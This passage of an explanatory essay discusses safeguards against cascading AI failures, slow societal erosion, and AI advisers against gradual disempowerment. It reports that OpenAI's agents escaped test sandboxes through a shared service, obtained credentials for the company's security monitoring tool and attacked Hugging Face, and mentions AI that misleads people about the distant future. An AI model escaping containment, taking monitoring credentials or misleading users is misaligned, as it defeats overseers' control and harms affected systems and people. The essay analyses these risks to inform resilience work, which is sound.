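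The details remain somewhat uncertain. The agents' records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors. One of the models that had taken part in the attack did this analysis.

### Safeguards and their limits

A trading halt gives people time to think. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. A badly designed halt can make a panic worse. China introduced halts at falls of 5% and 7% in January 2016 and abandoned them within a week, after investors had apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. A halt also requires someone with the power to stop the whole market, and nobody has that power over all the AI agents on the internet.

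**Rate limits** cap how much a system can do in a given time. Suppose the invented country's software could suspend only 20 people an hour without an official's approval. A typing error would then affect at most 200 people during a ten-hour night instead of thousands. But if the limit applied to each agent rather than to the whole group, 1,000 agents could stop payments to 20,000 people in the first hour.

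**Isolation** keeps a fault or an agent in one place. Companies usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment with restricted access to other systems. OpenAI's sandboxes failed because the agents shared a service they needed for their work. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to solve the problem. Isolation is even harder outside tests, because agents need access to other systems to be useful.

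Using different models makes it less likely that everything fails at once. If three regions use separate systems that each have a 1% chance of failing on a given night, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one night in a million. If they all use the same system, they fail together one night in a hundred. The rate for three different AI models is probably in between, because their errors overlap. Different models may also misunderstand one another, so a government that wants diversity may have to accept more miscoordination.

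**Manual fallback** keeps essential work going while the AI agents are off. The hypothetical country could keep 100 caseworkers practiced at deciding claims themselves. They might be enough to handle the most urgent claims, but only for a short time.

**Automated defence** can respond before a person has read the first alert, and OpenAI now wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents do. But these defences can become targets. In July OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Defences can also cause failures. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* puts the losses at about $5.4 billion.

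Safeguards don't have to be perfect to stop a cascade. Suppose each failure would cause two more without safeguards, and each safeguard blocks 30% of the further failures that reach it. One safeguard reduces R, the average number of failures each failure causes, from 2 to 1.4, so the cascade can still grow. Two reduce it to 0.98, and three to 0.69, at which point one failure leads to an average total of about three, including the first. This assumes that the safeguards work independently. If they all depend on the same AI model or login system, one fault could disable them together.

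Somebody therefore has to check the safeguards collectively. An advisory group at the Bank of England has proposed that financial regulators assess whether the wider system can observe, test and contain agents, as well as whether each firm uses them safely, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

### Do fast failures leave lasting damage?

Fast failures are often easy to recover from because they leave the underlying assets intact, as the flash crash did. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds, and most people had power again by the next morning. Power stations disconnect automatically when the grid becomes unstable, which spreads the blackout but protects the equipment. Several people died during the blackout, so a failure that engineers can reverse in a day may still do permanent harm.

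This optimism is less justified for assets that depend on confidence. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 units and has 20 in cash plus loans that will bring in 90 over time. It can eventually pay everyone. But if all its depositors want their money today, it has to sell the loans quickly, perhaps for 72, and the run itself leaves the bank 8 units short. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next, before regulators closed it. The bank also had real losses on its bonds, but it might have had more time to deal with them if customers had withdrawn their money more slowly.

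Recovery also requires people who can repair the system, money to pay them, and a public that will cooperate. Power came back in Spain and Portugal because engineers knew how to restart the grid and most people waited calmly. A slow harm could weaken all of these before a fast failure happens.

### When slow erosion meets a shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two routes to human extinction or permanent collapse. In the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society's resilience until an event it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

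To illustrate this with R, suppose again that each failure would set off two others if nobody intervened. At first, people and institutions prevent 80% of these knock-on failures, but that share falls by 2 percentage points a year as experts retire and trust declines.

| Year | Knock-on failures prevented | R | Average total from one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 70% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
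| 10 | 60% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 14 | 52% | 0.96 | 25 |
| 15 | 50% | 1 | No limit |

Resilience falls at a constant rate, but the damage from an ordinary failure grows slowly for ten years and then very quickly. A society in this position has years to correct the slow decline, but perhaps only minutes to act once a large cascade has begun. The average incident is three times as large in year 10 as at the start, which would give some warning, but only if somebody recorded small incidents.

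The table is too pessimistic because it leaves out what people learn from these incidents. About five weeks after the flash crash, American regulators approved new trading halts for individual shares. Changes like this lower R, so the outcome depends on whether society repairs its defences faster than they erode.

Kasirzadeh's own scenario is less precise. It is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Faked media have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens closely. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow, distrust hinders the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

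The scenario's trigger, a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, doesn't fit the hypothesis well. It would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so the scenario doesn't show that slow erosion made the difference. The scenario also leaves unclear which of the harms are necessary for collapse, such as whether society would still have collapsed if governments had kept inequality down but failed to stop the fake media. The figures for jobs and wealth are illustrations, and the argument doesn't depend on their exact size.

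One objection Kasirzadeh answers is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread fast, but most economies recovered, so it doesn't support the claim that a collapse would be permanent.

The other objection is that the theory is too complex to predict anything. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it shows the need to monitor how harms interact. But monitoring requires something to measure, and she leaves the critical thresholds to later research. She acknowledges that nobody has yet built and validated the dynamic models the theory needs, or identified signals that a threshold is near. Without such models and signals, the theory is hard to refute, because its supporters can explain any shock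 that society survives by saying that resilience hadn't fallen far enough.

The accumulative hypothesis therefore describes a plausible mechanism, but no forecast based on it has been tested. To make it testable, researchers could start with a shock that a society has survived, such as the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. They could then estimate how many engineers and how much money and public trust the two countries would have to lose before the same blackout lasted for weeks.

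## Could AI help society notice and correct harm sooner?

The invented country needed 10 years to restore its caseworkers: 4 to detect the harm, 3 for Parliament to act, and 3 to hire and train people. If AI cut detection to 1 year and Parliament's work to 2, the response would take 6 years, which fits even the shorter 9.6-year window. But even with instant detection and legislation, hiring and training would still take 3 years unless AI could also teach recruits faster.

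### Finding harm in payroll records

Official surveys are slow to reveal harm to a small group. The American government's monthly employment survey covers about 60,000 households, which probably include only a few dozen software developers in their early twenties. Payroll records cover far more people. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used the payroll company ADP's records of millions of workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for other changes at each firm.

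That result came 33 months after ChatGPT's release, but anyone with the data can now repeat the analysis every month. It is less certain that AI caused the fall in young workers' employment, because interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much the same pattern when they left technology firms out. In October 2025 Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption in the labour market as a whole. The two findings could both be right. If these young workers make up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall among them removes less than 0.3% of all jobs, too little to stand out in national figures.

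AI companies can also see how people use their products. Anthropic's Economic Index reported that the share of Claude conversations in which people handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in the roughly eight months to August 2025. No government survey would have found this so quickly. But the figures cover only one company's customers, and the company decides what to publish.

Laws now require companies to report some failures. The EU AI Act generally gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident with a high-risk system, and California gives developers of the most advanced models the same time for most critical incidents. These duties would help build the record of small failures that could reveal falling resilience. They are less useful against a slow harm that involves no failure. If the invented country's software decides every claim as its buyer intended, the country may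 lose all its caseworkers without having an incident to report.

### Can anyone measure influence?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) tried to measure how much say ordinary Americans have over their government. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to American policy from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government made each change within four years. After they accounted for the wishes of rich people and interest groups, the average citizen's wishes seemed to make almost no difference. Critics pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the questions. When they disagreed, middle-income Americans got their way 47% of the time.

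AI could make such studies much cheaper by matching thousands of polls to laws and budgets. It couldn't settle these researchers' disagreement about what counts as influence. It also couldn't remove the delay, because a study that allows four years for the government to respond is always at least four years behind.

A narrower measure would be easier to agree on. The invented country could count how many decisions officials are able to overturn and how many they do overturn, and check whether claimants did better when an official reviewed their cases. This would detect one way the public could lose influence over the state, though it wouldn't measure the public's influence over the whole state.

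### Warning signs before a tipping point

Some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. Scientists call this critical slowing down. Suppose that each month a system keeps a fraction *φ* of its previous deviation from normal, and that a random shock with variance 1 is added. The variance of the deviations settles at

*1 ÷ (1 − φ²).*

If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.3 to 5.3. The deviations get bigger and last longer even though the shocks stay the same size, so an observer might detect the danger without knowing where the tipping point is.

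Battu's model of society's problem-solving capacity behaves like this. We can calculate the recovery time from its equation, again assuming that completely unused capacity halves in 7 years.

| AI intensity | Capacity | Time to recover half of a small loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.954 | 2.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.713 | 10 years |
| 0.58 | 0.545 | 72 years |

The model's high state disappears at an intensity of about 0.583, so the slowing is real and very large. But it would be useless as a warning, because nobody can wait 72 years to measure a recovery. The method requires something that fluctuates faster, such as the backlog at the invented country's appeals office. The country could record how many weeks the office takes to clear it after each busy period. If that time rose from two weeks to nine while the number of appeals stayed the same, the office would be losing its spare capacity.

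These signals have a mixed record. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to a lake and saw warning signs more than a year before its food web had finished changing. But when Sarah Burthe and colleagues (2016) searched 126 long-term records of life in lakes and seas, about one case in ten was a correct warning, and the rest were false alarms or abrupt changes that came without warning. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues (2016) found that stock markets did not slow down before major crashes, although their prices did become more variable. A sudden shock can also push a healthy system past its tipping point without any slowing beforehand.

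False alarms are a bigger problem when collapses are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 public bodies are close to collapse, and a test detects 70% of them but raises an alarm at 10% of the healthy ones. It will produce 35 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 27% of its alarms will be correct. Alarms this accurate are good enough to decide where to send an inspector, but not to justify an expensive reform.

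Nobody has to act on a warning, even a correct one. In 1989, Canadian ministers allowed almost twice the cod catch that their own scientists had recommended.

### Helping people agree

The best-known test of AI as a mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements the group might agree on, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members rated the most promising statements and criticised the winner, which the AI then revised.

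More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The successful statements gave weight to the critics rather than simply adopting the majority's view.

The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the experiment doesn't show that AI is better than a skilled negotiator. The participants also had nothing to lose by agreeing. Two regions in a prisoner's dilemma could endorse the same statement about caseworkers and still both dismiss them. AI mediation seems more promising for the part of the 3 years that Parliament spends finding out what people would accept.

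Better forecasts might help where regions face an assurance game, in which each will keep its caseworkers if it is confident enough that the other will. A forecaster that both trust could give them that confidence. AI forecasters have become good at short-term questions. Researchers usually score them by the average squared error of their probabilities, where lower is better. For example, giving a 70% chance to something that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave the best model a score of 0.101 and expert human forecasters 0.081. It projected that models would match the experts around the end of 2026.

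Forecasts of slow harm are harder to trust because we can't check them soon enough. A model that has predicted thousands of events correctly over three months has no comparable record of predicting how much influence voters will have in 20 years.

### Writing rules faster

Governments have started to use AI in lawmaking. In 2025 the British government tested Consult, a tool that sorts public comments into themes, on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Its results closely matched those of officials. The same year, the United Arab Emirates said it would use AI to help write and amend its laws, which it expected to make lawmaking 70% faster. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations and have them ready for White House review within 30 days.

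However, drafting was never the main reason American workplace safety rules took seven years. A hastily drafted rule that a judge later strikes down could even lengthen the response. Speed also helps people who want fewer rules. In 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, built an AI tool to find federal regulations to abolish.

Opponents of a rule can use AI too. When the US Federal Communications Commission consulted the public on internet regulation in 2017, it received over 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models make fake comments easier to write and harder to recognise. An agency might then need AI just to read comments as quickly as it did before.

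### How ready is a society?

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find weaknesses in a country's readiness before a harm occurs. It divides readiness into three categories and lists things to count in each. The last column shows these categories applied to the invented country.

| Category | What it covers | Example for cyberattacks | Example for benefit claims |
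|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Conditions that make harm more likely or worse | Reliance on digital services | Share of claims that no person examines |
| Coping capacity | Ability to respond just after a shock | Available security specialists | Caseworkers who could take over tomorrow |
| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term measures that reduce the risk | Training of future specialists | Apprenticeships for new caseworkers |

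In a trial on Australia, Gandhi and colleagues found gaps in medical stockpiles and in government cybersecurity. They did not give the country an overall score. Nobody has defined how much readiness is enough, and many of the available sources only rank countries against one another, so a country could come top even if every country was badly prepared.

So far the framework covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, not slow structural harm. A single assessment also can't reveal a decline, because it describes only one moment. Repeating the assessment would be simple, provided each one used the original baseline. A harder problem is that coping and adapting can conflict. Restoring a service exactly as it was may be the wrong response if the old arrangement caused the harm.

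Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, apply the framework in the other direction, assessing how a company that supplies AI agents affects everyone else's readiness. Society depends more on the company's agents as they spread, but the company can also supply tools that let customers spot and stop failures. Simons and colleagues tried the method on Microsoft's public documents, which are better evidence of a company's promises than of its actions. They also warn that talk of resilience can shift responsibility from the companies that create a risk to the people who must live with it.

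### Advisers that warn of lost control

The most ambitious hope is that AI will tell people directly when they are losing control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that if developers learn to make AI reliably honest, presidents and the heads of AI companies will have very capable assistants to warn them that they are heading for disaster. He finds it hard to see why they would then continue.

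In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) extends this to everybody. Each person would have a loyal AI adviser that could invest their savings as skilfully as a bank's AI does, and notice when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. Greenblatt thinks the problem would be mostly solved if people had such advisers while they still had power.

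An AI adviser might favor the company that made it, so Greenblatt would require AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models. Many firms could then compete to offer the most loyal adviser, without anyone having to publish a dangerous model. He also wants companies to release new models more often, so the public's advisers aren't much weaker than the companies' own. His post is the clearest version of the idea, though he wrote it in about an hour and a half and calls its proposals quick guesses.

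**People may not ask.** Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suggested in an online comment that there may be a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. As president of Venezuela, Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have warned him against price controls, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen. Officials also ask narrower questions than we might hope. The invented country's finance minister is more likely to ask how to cut costs without bad headlines than whether claimants are losing their say.

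Byrnes did not settle on this view. He also gave the optimistic answer that people don't want bad things to happen and will ask what they can do once they hear that something bad is coming. Developers could train AI to give more weight to what people would want after reflection. But then the AI would be steering its users towards wisdom they hadn't asked for, which fits poorly with the aim of keeping them in control.

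**People may not be free to act.** Duvenaud, replying to Greenblatt's criticism of the gradual disempowerment paper, accepted that loyal AI advisers might be enough to prevent disempowerment. He thinks it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder as everybody gets smarter together. If cooperation is difficult, he wrote, "we might walk into a trap with eyes wide open". For example, suppose several small states in an arms race each have a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a treaty, or they might race to make threats they can't withdraw, while the state with the weakest diplomat rejects any complicated deal for fear of a trick.

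He made a similar point about elected leaders in the interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Politicians who rely on AI advice may represent voters better for a while. They will also promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, but competition may leave them no workable way to do either, however often voters demand it.

Ordinary people could have even fewer options. One commenter on Greenblatt's post asked what a loyal adviser should recommend to a labourer whom robots have completely outclassed and who has nothing to bargain with. This objection is strong if the advice arrives late, but weaker if the adviser can warn in year 5 that the caseworkers' threat to strike will stop working in year 14, since they could still use that threat to win a lasting law.

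**The advice may be filtered.** Another participant in the debate imagined asking an honest AI about gradual disempowerment. The AI confirms the danger and says that the government needs drastic reform, but adds that its overseers would object if it helped with that, and offers mental health tips instead. Even if nobody censors the advice, a citizen with one modest adviser may face a government that runs tens of thousands of better ones. Kulveit (2025) makes this imbalance his main objection in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that states and corporations also pursue goals and will have their own AI. He expects personal advisers to help at the margin, but thinks people will also need a state designed to empower its citizens.

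People may also choose to rely on AI that is misleading or biased. In Davidson's scenario of near-universal disempowerment, the AI that reassures people is accurate about things they can easily check and misleading only about the distant future, so everyday experience gives them no reason to distrust it. Duvenaud expects people to keep relying on AI even when they know it is biased, much as they rely on Wikipedia, because most will have nothing better.

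Advisers therefore seem useful for informing people who still have votes and bargaining power, but a poor substitute for either. The case for them also assumes that they would judge the situation correctly.

### How far can people trust the warnings?

A government could test an AI adviser on past decisions before relying on it, but the test would need many cases. Suppose the adviser picks the more successful policy in 55 of 92 pairs, or 60%. Tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 25, so some of the adviser's advantage over chance might be luck. Its training data might also have included the policies' results.

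Models learn most easily from tasks with answers that a computer can check. It is harder to train them to judge whether a society is losing control of its institutions, because slow harms provide few cases to learn from and nobody can quickly find out which answer was right. One participant in the debate over gradual disempowerment therefore thought that companies might build AI that is excellent at profitable work but poor at understanding this kind of problem. The opposing view is that AI as capable as people at everything would notice whatever people could notice, and that if it couldn't solve the problem, people couldn't either.

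Asking an adviser to explain its conclusions has limits too. Duvenaud expects that decision-makers will usually be wrong about something important even after consulting a model at length. He points out that if we asked only that the adviser never mislead them into a wrong decision, we would in effect be asking it to talk them into the decision it considers right. They would then lose much of their chance to correct its mistakes.

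Even good records help only if somebody interprets them correctly. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before it discovered that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The invented country has the harder task of finding a pattern in thousands of decisions that each look normal.
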